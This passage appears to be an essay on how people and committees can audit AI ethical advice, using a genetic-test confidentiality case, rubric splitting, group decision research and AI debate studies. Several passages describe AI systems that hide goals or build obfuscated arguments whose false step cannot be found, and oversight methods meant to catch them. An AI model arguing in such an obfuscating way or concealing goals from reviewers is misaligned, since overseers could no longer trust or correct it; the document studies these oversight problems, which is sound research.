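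Splitting a case into separate questions can also help identify cases that people are likely to disagree about, which a single score can miss. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026), a cheap moderation model answered separate questions about 142,658 online comments, such as whether each was an insult or a threat. When a comment from the quarter that people disagreed about most was compared with one from the rest, the model's confidence in its overall answer identified the disputed comment 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Its uncertainty across the separate questions did so 75% of the time. Splitting did not help a specialist tool whose confidence already reflected human disagreement. A hospital might similarly use uncertain answers to a rubric to decide which cases need a second auditor.

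These results are only indirect evidence about people. A model can reread the whole text for every question without getting tired, so splitting may solve a problem that affects models less than people. Most of these studies also count an AI judge as right when it matches human ratings, which assumes that the people rated well. An auditor has to catch cases where a confident and plausible analysis is wrong, and a judge that agrees closely with typical raters may still miss them.

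### Choosing the questions

People's accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the questions. In *RubricBench* (2026), people picked the better of two AI answers 92% of the time with rubrics that people had written, and 61% of the time with rubrics from a Gemini model. An AI judge's accuracy fell from 83% to 54% with the same change in rubrics. Guessing would be right half the time, so a bad rubric can leave people doing little better than guessing. The study had no group without a rubric, so it doesn't show that a good rubric beats none.

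Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, let a model do the splitting. GPT-5 mini divided difficult questions into about nine parts each, answered the parts it was sure of, and passed the rest to people recruited online. It then combined all the answers. The results varied enormously by subject:

| Task | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
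|---|---|
| Questions about long stories | +25 |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 |
| Factual questions that need a web search | +10 |
| Detecting deception | 0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −41.7 |

There were only 122 test questions across all the tasks, so each figure is rough. People contributed almost nothing to the gain on long stories, since they received just 0.5% of those parts. Xu and colleagues think the method worked where the parts were independent of one another. It failed on deception because the parts the model created covered the subject of a conversation, such as gardening, but not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

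For the gene case, this evidence suggests that the committee can separate the legal duty from the family's relations, because neither changes the weight of the other. It should keep the father's refusal and his misunderstanding in one question, such as whether the refusal expresses an informed choice. Members should answer before they hear one another, so that their errors are less correlated, and they should have the whole file, which the judges in Ought's experiment did not have. They also need enough time, since extra questions seem to make verdicts worse once they become a burden. If the weight of each remaining point mostly doesn't depend on the others, a fixed formula for combining the answers is reasonable. Otherwise the committee should look at the separate answers together before weighing them.

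Dividing a case like this requires understanding it quite well, perhaps nearly well enough to audit the advice unaided. Splitting therefore makes most sense for decisions that recur. A hospital that sees dozens of disputes over genetic tests can reuse its questions, find out which ones missed something, and revise them. Lovallo et al. recommend this kind of review for companies' repeated decisions. For a new kind of dilemma, the auditor has to work out the questions and the answers at the same time.

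## When does splitting a case lead the auditor astray?

An auditor can answer every question on a rubric correctly and still approve bad advice. The rubric's fixed weights may be wrong for the case, or its author may have left out the one question that mattered. When several people share the work, their sound answers can combine into a contradiction, and in a long argument a false step can be almost impossible to find. Some of these failures are easy to fix, but fixing others requires the work that splitting was meant to save.

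### Considerations that don't add up

A weighted rubric gives a consideration the same number of points whatever else is true of the case. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in *The additive fallacy* (1988) that moral considerations don't generally work this way.

He was criticizing a common style of argument in ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the classic example, from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Smith seems no worse than Jones, though Smith killed and Jones only let someone die. Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die.

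Kagan pointed out that this conclusion rests on an unstated premise that if a factor matters morally, changing it while everything else stays the same always changes how good or bad the act is. That would be true if an act's moral status were the sum of separate contributions, one from each factor. But someone could find a matching pair of cases in which killing seems far worse than letting die. If such pairs proved anything general, killing would be both worse and no worse than letting die. Kagan also asked why moral factors should add rather than, say, multiply. If the badness of a disease is multiplied by the daughter's chance of having it, the result is zero when she didn't inherit the variant, however terrible the disease.

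The table uses made-up rubric weights for the gene case to show the combined effect of the father's refusal and his misunderstanding.

| | He understands the test | He misunderstands it |
|---|---|---|
| He has refused | 5 against telling | 2 against telling |
| Nobody has asked him | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the misunderstanding is worth 3 points in favour of telling the daughter, but in the bottom row it is worth nothing, so no fixed score fits both. An auditor who scores it separately will probably give it zero, because by itself it favours neither side. She then leaves the refusal at 5 and wrongly approves the AI's advice, as she would if she treated "confidentiality" as a single chunk.

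Sometimes no set of points can produce even the right verdicts. *A dilemma for reasons additivity* (Keeling, 2021) discusses John Horty's example of going for a run. Heat is a reason not to run, and so is rain, but rain makes heat more bearable. Suppose one should run if it is both hot and raining, or neither, but not if it is only hot or only raining. Keeling gives heat a weight *h* and rain a weight *r*, adds each weight when the factor is present, subtracts it when the factor is absent, and recommends running if the total is at least zero. To rule out running in dry heat, *h* − *r* must be negative, and to rule out running in cool rain, *r* − *h* must be negative. The two always sum to zero, so they can't both be negative. Changing the pass mark doesn't help.

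People who think reasons do add up can reply that the real reason is how unpleasant the run would be, not the heat or the rain, and that unpleasantness may simply add to other considerations. This is plausible as a claim about ethics, but it doesn't save the auditor much work. Whoever answers the rubric question "Would the run be unpleasant?" still has to think about heat and rain together.

### Reasons that change sides

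Jonathan Dancy goes further than Kagan. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he sets out his holism about reasons, the view that a fact can be a reason for an action in one case, a reason against it in another, and no reason at all in a third.

Dancy begins with reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Reasons for action vary too. A law against something is usually a reason not to do it, but if the law interferes with people's private lives, it can be a reason to do it in protest. Dancy then argues that it would be strange if moral reasons alone always counted the same way, especially as nobody can say with confidence which reasons are moral.

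That last step is the easiest to dispute. Some of Dancy's opponents think that certain basic moral reasons, such as justice or honesty, always count in the same direction, and that the reasons that do vary derive from these. Dancy doubts that the virtues are so consistent. He writes that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that this hardly counts in favour of doing it.

Another reply is to write the conditions into the reason. A promise made under duress may not bind anyone, so perhaps the real reason to act is that one freely promised to do something that isn't immoral. Dancy answers that this list of conditions has no obvious end. He adds that the absence of duress allows a promise to be a reason to act but isn't itself a reason.

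An auditor can use the written-in condition, by asking whether the father's refusal was informed, without settling what to call it. The worry that the list of conditions could be endless is more practical. His wife may have pressed him to refuse, he may have been too ill to think clearly, or he may have changed his mind since. Each condition accounts for one interaction, makes the question harder to answer, and works only if the author thought of it.

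Philosophers have names for these conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates with a funny remark. An appreciative audience enables the humour to be a reason for making the remark. If the remark is also offensive, that may defeat the reason completely. A gloomy mood that needs breaking intensifies the reason, and other facts may attenuate, or weaken, it. In the gene case, the misunderstanding attenuates the refusal and treatability intensifies the preventable harm. A rubric's author could ask, for each consideration, what would enable, defeat, intensify or attenuate it.

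Philosophers still dispute whether that exercise can ever be complete. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept for the sake of argument that reasons vary, but think moral knowledge requires a limited number of considerations that affect one another in regular ways. If they are right, a hospital could gradually build a nearly complete rubric for disputes over genetic tests. It couldn't copy one from moral theory, because, as Kagan (1992) says in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, a good theory should explain which factors outweigh which in complex cases, but theorists almost never work this out in detail.

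### The branch nobody drew

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. For *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start. People estimated the share of starting failures that belonged to each branch, including the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and "all other problems". Some saw the full tree, and others saw a version without three of its main branches.

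People with the full tree put about 8% of failures under "all other problems" and 39% under the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. A second group saw a tree without those three branches, so they should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. Experienced garage mechanics also overlooked much of what was missing, though Heuer reports that they did better than other people and moved about half of the missing failures to "all other problems".

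A rubric's final line, which asks for "any other concerns", is much like that last branch. If auditors treat it the same way, they will assume that the listed questions cover nearly everything. The experiments measured estimates of how often cars fail, so they don't show how many moral considerations an auditor would overlook. They do suggest that expertise only partly solves the problem and that a catch-all line isn't enough. In the experiments, adding more detail to the tree changed people's estimates only slightly.

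Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations, each of which would call for a different fix. People may fail to think of the missing causes, in which case auditors should write down their own considerations before they see the rubric. They may be unsure where a cause belongs and file a starter-motor fault under the battery, which clearer headings would prevent. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important, in which case auditors need a warning that the rubric may be incomplete, preferably with an example of something an earlier version missed.

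Splitting a case can also mislead an auditor when each part is true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. In Ought's experiment with film reviews, one false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the review emphasised the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spreading. Together they seem to support the claim, but the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed this, and the expert assigned to rebut the claim couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations from the review. Auditors should be able to object in their own words that a claim doesn't follow from its subclaims, even when the subclaims are true.

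### More lines, more weight

People tend to give a topic more weight when it is divided into more parts. In the fault-tree experiments, people judged a branch to be more important when they saw it split into two. Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found something similar in 1988 when they asked people to weight three objectives, described using between three and six attributes. People gave more weight to the objectives described in more detail under several different weighting methods.

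Splitting a criterion in a rubric can have the same effect through simple arithmetic. Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted criteria: confidentiality, the daughter's health and the family's relations. An AI analysis that discusses only confidentiality would score 33%. If the rubric's writer splits confidentiality into the refusal, the promise and the privacy of medical records, it accounts for three of five criteria, and the same analysis would score 60%, although nobody decided that confidentiality had become more important. Weighting each criterion doesn't prevent this. MoReBench allows at most 3 points per criterion, so a topic with six criteria can be worth 18 points, while a topic with one can be worth at most 3.

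Overlapping criteria can also reverse a verdict. With the right weights, the balance in the gene case is 2 in favour of telling the daughter. Adding a line for "the father's privacy", with a weight of 3, would make it 1 against, even though the refusal and the promise already cover his privacy. How an auditor divides the factors can therefore change the score, although Kagan remarks that it is mostly a matter of convenience whether one talks about a group of factors or about parts of a single factor.

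One fix is to agree on each topic's share of the score before anyone writes the criteria, then divide that share among the topic's criteria. The people who set the shares shouldn't see a detailed list first, since the detail seems to affect their judgement. A hospital can also merge the criteria for one topic and rescore a few old cases. If the verdicts change, they depended partly on how someone had split the topic into criteria.

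### Three consistent auditors and an inconsistent committee

Suppose the ethics committee agrees to reject the AI's advice if, and only if, the father's refusal was uninformed and early treatment would spare the daughter serious harm. This rule fits the made-up weights, under which either fact alone still leaves the reasons against telling her stronger. Three members answer as follows.

| | Was the refusal uninformed? | Would treatment spare her serious harm? | Should we reject the advice? |
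|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | yes | yes | yes |
| Auditor B | yes | no | no |
| Auditor C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | **no** |

The committee breaks the rule even though every member follows it. Its majority answers to the two factual questions require it to reject the advice, but a majority votes to keep it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can guarantee consistent results if it has to accept every consistent set of opinions, treat all members alike, and settle each question by the same method, using only the members' answers to that question.

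The committee therefore has to choose whether to vote on the two premises and apply the rule to get the verdict, or to vote on the verdict alone. To see how this choice could affect accuracy, suppose each member judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| What is true | Correct if they vote on the premises | Correct if they vote on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
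| Both premises, so the advice is wrong | 80% | 70% |
| Only one premise, so the advice is right | 91% | 93% |

Voting on the premises catches more bad advice and raises slightly more false alarms. Sensitivity improves a little, from a d′ of about 2.0 to 2.2. But this assumes the rule is right. If the only treatment is dangerous during pregnancy and the rule doesn't mention that danger, members who vote on the verdict can still take it into account. The committee should choose its method before it sees the answers, so that nobody can pick whichever vote gives the result they want.

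### Twenty-three checks

The rubrics in MoReBench average 23 criteria. If an auditor judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time and her errors are independent, she gets all 23 right only 31% of the time (0.95²³). To get all 23 right 95% of the time, she would need to be 99.8% accurate on each.

How much this matters depends on how she combines the answers. If the criteria have equal weight, one wrong answer changes the score by about 4 percentage points, which affects the verdict only when the score is already near the pass mark. Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel. But if a single failed criterion is enough for rejection, she will reject 69% of sound analyses and pass less than 2% of analyses with one flaw. Under a weighted total, one error can also be decisive if it affects how much everything else should count, such as an error about whether the father understood the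 test.

But errors are rarely independent. If the laboratory tested the wrong man's blood, the auditor will be wrong about the daughter's risk, the treatment and the danger to her pregnancy. Shared causes like this concentrate errors in fewer cases, which makes a perfect audit more likely than 31%. They also make the cases with errors much harder to recognise, since the answers that might have revealed a mistake are wrong too. Judges can also lean towards the same mistake. In Ought's experiment, the average judge thought most steps were more likely true than false, including steps that the experts had written to be false.

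Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that correlated errors are a serious obstacle to using AI agents for safety research. They imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the papers were independent, together they would be very reassuring. But they might all assume the same theory of how models behave, and all fail if it is wrong. To illustrate with invented figures, if each paper has an independent one-in-five chance of being misleading, all ten will be misleading about once in ten million times. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the shared theory is false and makes every paper misleading, the risk that all ten are misleading is at least one in ten.

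Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others are less obvious, such as those that come from agents with the same training data or human reviewers with the same biases. Checking papers in pairs may not reveal the connection. For example, if someone tosses two coins and records each result and whether they match, any two of those three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Reading only a few key papers makes the evidence easier to combine, but the reader then has to trust whoever chose them.

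Bowkis and colleagues make an argument about safety research and report no experiment. Their argument applies to split audits because it describes what happens when someone judges the parts well but combines them badly. They suggest borrowing a diagram from safety engineering that shows which uncertainties depend on which others. An auditor could do a simple version by marking every answer that relies on the gene test and asking what the verdict would be if the test were wrong. If the verdict changes, repeating the test is probably more useful than asking a second auditor to read the same file.

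### A flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a more troubling failure that had appeared in experiments on debate. In an obfuscated argument, every step looks plausible, but the conclusion is false and nobody can work out which step is wrong.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using prime numbers. A quick test can show that an enormous number isn't prime without finding anything that divides it. Suppose an AI claims that such a number is prime, and splits this into many smaller claims: no number in the first range divides it, no number in the second range divides it, and so on. At least one of these smaller claims must be false. To find it, an opponent would have to find a number that divides the original, which no known method can do efficiently for very large numbers.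 If there are a thousand smaller claims and only one is false, an opponent who picks one at random has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the error.

A moral argument can leave an auditor in a similar position without any hard mathematics. Suppose the AI in the gene case gives the refusal 3 points instead of 2, the promise 2.5 instead of 2, the family's relations 1.5 instead of 1 and the preventable harm 6.5 instead of 7. Each figure is within a point of the right one, and a reasonable person might defend any of them. The points against speaking now add up to 7, which is more than the 6.5 for preventable harm, so the AI concludes that the doctor should stay silent. An auditor may be sure that this conclusion is wrong but find no particular step to object to.

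Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate that doesn't require anyone to find the flaw in an argument. One AI, the prover, makes claims and splits them into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, only judges how likely each claim is to be true.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the more the estimator agrees with its answer.
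2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. If these new probabilities imply that the earlier one was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points. If they imply the opposite, it loses points.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim to split further, and they repeat the process for higher stakes.
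6. At the bottom, human judgement settles a small claim directly, and the prover gains or loses according to how far off the estimator was.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, knowing that one is false but not which. The estimator can be certain that the main claim is false and still give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that subclaim the same way, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover can't show that the estimator is badly wrong about anything, so it earns very little.

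### What the theorem assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover whose argument meets two conditions can guarantee itself a particular reward, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that if a prover often lies, the estimator can keep its reward below that level, using only moderately more computation than the prover. This second result holds without the two conditions, so it covers obfuscated arguments. Training that rewards winning should therefore produce a prover that is usually right, provided the training works well enough that the estimator keeps finding good responses to the prover's strategy.

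One condition is that the prover can correctly answer every question that comes up as it divides the argument. The other is stability, which limits how much small errors in the parts can affect the conclusion. Suppose each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, and the errors fall in the most damaging pattern possible. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong.)

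For example, suppose two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works. Errors would have to affect a quarter of those studies to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all 23 steps of an argument to be true, a single error overturns it, so ρ is 23. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of times the argument divides. If it divides twice, the reward is 1/64 for the drug studies and about 1/12,000 for the 23-step argument, which would be a very weak training signal.

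Some moral judgements are probably stable enough that a mistake about one consideration won't matter, as when many separate considerations all support telling someone the truth. The verdict in the gene case is less stable, because it changes if the disease turns out to be untreatable or if the father understood the test after all. Auditors most need help with close cases like this.

If every way of dividing an argument is unstable, the protocol rejects the argument even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, which makes sense if the argument is for trusting a powerful AI. Rejection is less obviously safe if the AI has correctly argued that a doctor should warn a patient about a treatable disease.

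The requirement to answer every question correctly is harder to meet in ethics. Dividing the gene case eventually leads to questions on which thoughtful people may never agree, such as how much an uninformed refusal should count. The theorem assumes that human judgements on these smallest questions are correct. If people share a moral blind spot, the prover will learn to argue in line with it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name systematic human error as a problem for future work. Bowkis and colleagues similarly object that oversight methods in general assume one person can judge each part clearly and correctly.

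The formal guarantee is also demanding. Suppose ρ is 4, the argument divides twice, and a hospital wants the prover to be right at least 90% of the time. The theorem then requires each condition to hold in all but about 0.03% of cases. Training might work well even if the conditions fail more often, but the paper contains no experiments that test this.

A case with many interacting considerations may also be hard to split. The estimator has to give a probability for every combination of subclaims, which is 4 combinations for two subclaims and 256 for eight. It can then account for subclaims that tend to be true or false together, which is part of what Bowkis and colleagues find missing from other methods. But the bound on its computation includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of subclaims in one step. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and nearly 17 million for eight. The prover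 would therefore have to divide the case into small groups and keep interacting considerations together, which may not be possible if most of them interact.

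## Does discussion among people, or debate between AIs, help?

An ethics committee can also audit a case with many considerations without splitting it up. Its members can read different parts of the file, remember different things and correct each other's mistakes, so together they can keep track of more considerations than any of them could alone. But groups often lose this advantage because they mostly discuss what every member already knows.

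### Facts that only one person knows

Suppose three committee members audit the AI's advice not to tell the daughter. All three know about the father's refusal, the doctor's promise, the family's relationships and the preventable harm. Only the geneticist knows that early treatment works well, and only the nurse knows that the father misunderstood his test. The table uses the same made-up weights as before.

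| Who is judging | Against telling | For telling | The AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chair, who knows neither fact | 8 | 3 | approve |
| The geneticist | 8 | 7 | approve |
| The nurse | 5 | 3 | approve |
| All three, if they pool their facts | 5 | 7 | reject |

The members would vote unanimously for the wrong option, even though each had weighed her own facts correctly. Unlike in the discursive dilemma, the result would not look inconsistent. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the members can see which option is best only by pooling their facts.

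*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the original experiment. Groups of four students chose between three imaginary candidates for student body president. There were 16 facts about each candidate, including eight good points for the best candidate and four for each of the others. In some groups, every member read everything. In the rest, each member read only two of the best candidate's good points but all four of his bad ones, although the group had every fact between them. In one version, the facts made members lean towards the same weaker candidate, and in another they divided members between two weaker candidates.

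| | Everyone had all the facts | Facts spread out, members leaning one way | Facts spread out, members divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who preferred the best candidate before discussion | 67% | 25% | 21% |
| Members who preferred him afterwards | 85% | 20% | 17% |
| Groups that chose him | 83% | 24% | 12% |

When the facts were spread out among members, discussion left them slightly further from the best choice than before, even though Stasser and Titus had warned everyone that other members might know different things. Only seven of these groups chose the best candidate, and all seven included at least two members who had preferred him from the start.

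Part of the explanation is simple probability. A fact that four people know has four chances of coming up, while a fact that one person knows has one. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability *p*, independently of the others, and *n* people know it, the group hears it with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that a person mentions a fact she knows | Fact that four people know | Fact that one person knows | Ratio |
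|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97% | 60% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 76% | 30% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 10% | 3.4 |

When a case involves more considerations, each member probably mentions a smaller share of what she knows, so the imbalance should get worse. Discussion is even less likely to reveal an interaction between two considerations, because members have to mention both. In the gene case, the committee needs to hear about the treatment and the misunderstanding. If each independently has a 30% chance of coming up, both will come up only 9% of the time.

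Members also tend to bring up facts that support their own favourite. After the discussions, students in the groups with scattered facts remembered more of the winner's good points than before, while those who had read everything remembered fewer of the winner's bad points. Stasser and Titus suggest that 48 facts may have overloaded these students, who coped by mainly discussing facts that favoured the popular candidate. The researchers had collected the written descriptions before the discussion began, so a committee that can consult the file as it talks should do somewhat better.

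Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were spread out among members than when everyone had all of them. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, report two correlations from the same meta-analysis. Decision quality correlated at 0.56 with how much of their unique information members pooled, and at 0.25 with how much the discussion focused on such information. Mentioning each fact may therefore matter more than dwelling on it, though groups that pool their facts well may also be better at deciding.

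In Winquist and Larson (1998), *Information pooling*, groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They talked more about the facts they all had, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how many of the unshared facts they discussed. If the same is true of audits, a committee could discuss the father's refusal and the doctor's promise for an hour without improving its audit, if every member already knew about both.

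Higher stakes don't seem to solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups still chose the worse option most of the time, even though they had money at stake and the researchers had made sure that members wanted the same things. *Zoom and its Discontents* found that clinical teams were also more likely to misdiagnose when the facts were spread among their members.

These tasks were simpler than an ethical audit in that no fact changed the importance of another. The best candidate for president was the one with the most good points. In the gene case, a committee that heard every fact would still have to notice that the misunderstanding weakens the refusal.

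### Why hearing the facts may not be enough

In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates. Instead of holding a discussion, the participants then read a record of one in which every fact had come out. They still hardly ever found the best candidate, apparently because they judged the new facts in light of the preference they had already formed. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even if they exchanged everything they knew.

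An AI's recommendation could create the same kind of early preference. If all the committee members read the advice first, they may treat whatever they learn later as a minor qualification. They may also influence one another by announcing their verdicts too soon. In one experiment described by Nicholson and colleagues, 40% of groups found the best option when they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they exchanged preferences first. A hospital could easily adopt the facts-first rule.

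Adding more people is less promising. Larger groups talk for longer and discuss more of what everyone knows, but they don't necessarily bring out more of the facts that only some members know, or make better decisions, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Tausczik and Huang, in *The Impact of Group Size on the Discovery of Hidden Profiles*, found that people in medium-sized online discussions did best. Members of larger groups shared more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings.

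Groups can also give members opposing roles. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues had each member of a three-person group argue for a different candidate. This brought out more facts, but Nicholson and colleagues report that the decisions were no better. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the best option is harder to see.

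Jurors all hear the same evidence, so complicated trials test how a group handles a large or difficult body of facts, rather than facts scattered among its members. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided several thousand criminal trials. The judges agreed with the jury roughly three-quarters of the time, and disagreed no more often in trials they considered difficult. In 1994, Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod reported on 160 trials, separating the amount of information from the difficulty of the evidence and the law. They also found no clear sign that judges and juries disagreed more in complex trials.

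That is mildly encouraging, but a jury and a judge could agree and both be wrong. A judge who hears the same long trial may simplify it in the same way, and legal professionals seem to rely on only a few factors themselves.

### Two AIs and a human judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AIs, in which two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers and a person, or a weaker AI, judges which one is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

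Debate might help an auditor notice omissions in particular. If the AI that defends silence doesn't mention the father's misunderstanding, the opposing AI can win by pointing it out, and the auditor can check the claim against the clinic's notes. Debate may also leave her less to weigh, since if the two AIs agree on six of the eight considerations, she can concentrate on the two in dispute. But she then has to trust that the AIs are right about the six, and two copies of the same model may share a blind spot. She also still has to work out how the disputed points affect the verdict, and an obfuscated argument may leave the honest AI unable to show which step is false.

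The largest recent test with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only gave up on researching them. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single copy, which argued for the false statement about half the time and the true one otherwise. Both groups then chose again.

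Some people who read a debate also discussed it, either with other participants for 3 to 10 minutes or with two AIs. The researchers later grouped people who had read the same debate into imaginary trios and calculated how each trio would have voted. In the weighted vote, more confident people's votes counted more.

| Method | Number | Right at first | Right after the debate or advocate | Right after discussion |
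|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single AI advocate | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote | 72 trios | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, weighted vote | 72 trios | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Only the improvements from debate alone and from both kinds of vote were statistically significant. Another group, who answered a question on a related topic after the debate, also improved, but not significantly.

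The single advocate led more people to change their answers than the debate did, but about half of those changes were to the wrong answer. Of the 80 people who questioned the advocate, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Of the 92 who read a debate, 19 switched to the right answer and only 4 to the wrong one. The advocate also raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 for the debate. Someone auditing an ordinary AI justification is in much the same position as the people with one advocate, so feeling more confident after reading it is weak evidence that she has judged it well.

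Accuracy after a debate was still low, at 57.6%. Guessing would be right half the time, and with 92 people, the result is compatible with a true rate from about 47% to 68%. The debate group also had more room to improve because it started well below the advocate group. People who began with a false belief about the general topic improved from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong.

Discussion after the debate made people more confident but no more accurate. Among the 127 who discussed it with other people, six gave up a wrong answer and seven gave up a right one. The hidden-profile experiments suggest a reason. These people had all read the same debate, so they had few new facts to offer one another. A committee whose members had read different parts of the file might gain more from talking, if they brought up what they had read.

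### What voting adds

Voting looks like the best method in the table, but the debate probably accounts for most of its gain. If three people are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, their majority is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Across the three experiments that supplied people for the trios, individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate. At that rate, the formula predicts that a majority of three will be right about 63% of the time, almost exactly what Carro and colleagues found. Under the same formula, a group is right less often than its members when they are right less than half the time, which may help explain why the trios started so low. Weighting the votes by confidence gave the right answer in 47 of 72 trios instead of 45, too small a difference to show that the weighting helped.

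Voting can't uncover a hidden profile either. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people judge a suspect. Each knows both incriminating facts but only one of the three exonerating facts, so they all vote guilty. Weighting their votes by confidence doesn't change the verdict. The ethics committee should therefore collect the facts its members know before it counts their votes.

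Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI judges and found a more worrying effect of discussion. They instructed some judges to begin with true beliefs about a topic and others with false ones. Some panels were copies of one model, and others combined different models with different personas. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion.

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who gave up the wrong answer |
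|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges who were right gave way more often than judges who were wrong, even though they had reported more confidence. In the mixed panels, judges who were wrong gave way more often. This contrast was statistically clear only with seven judges, and it is unclear whether the different models or the different personas caused it. The judges with false beliefs may also have followed their instructions more rigidly. The results are another reason for members of human committees to record their answers before they hear one another, though they don't show that a committee with similar training would silence a member who was right.

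### When debate helps

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream science, judged claims about COVID-19. When two copies of GPT-4o, now an old model, argued opposite sides and people could question both, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single AI adviser defended a randomly chosen side, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The ten-point gap in final accuracy came mainly from people with mainstream beliefs. Among the sceptics, the difference between debate and a single adviser wasn't statistically significant.

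The published figures also allow a comparison between good and bad advice. After hearing a single adviser, people were right 84% of the time when it defended the true answer and 37% when it defended the false one. If *q* is the share of cases in which the adviser is right, people's accuracy would be:

0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

This exceeds the 70% that people reached with debate once *q* is above about 0.7. So if an AI's advice is usually right, people could be more accurate overall with a single adviser than with a debate, provided they respond to the advice in the same way. But they would still accept most of its bad advice, which an audit is meant to catch. Applying the ten-point advantage directly to a hospital whose AI is right nine times out of ten would be misleading.

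In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI solved a programming or logic problem, a second chose whether to agree with the solution, and a weaker AI judged it. This meant no AI had to defend an answer it would reject. The second AI's criticism helped in three of five combinations of models, where judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions without rejecting many more of the right ones.

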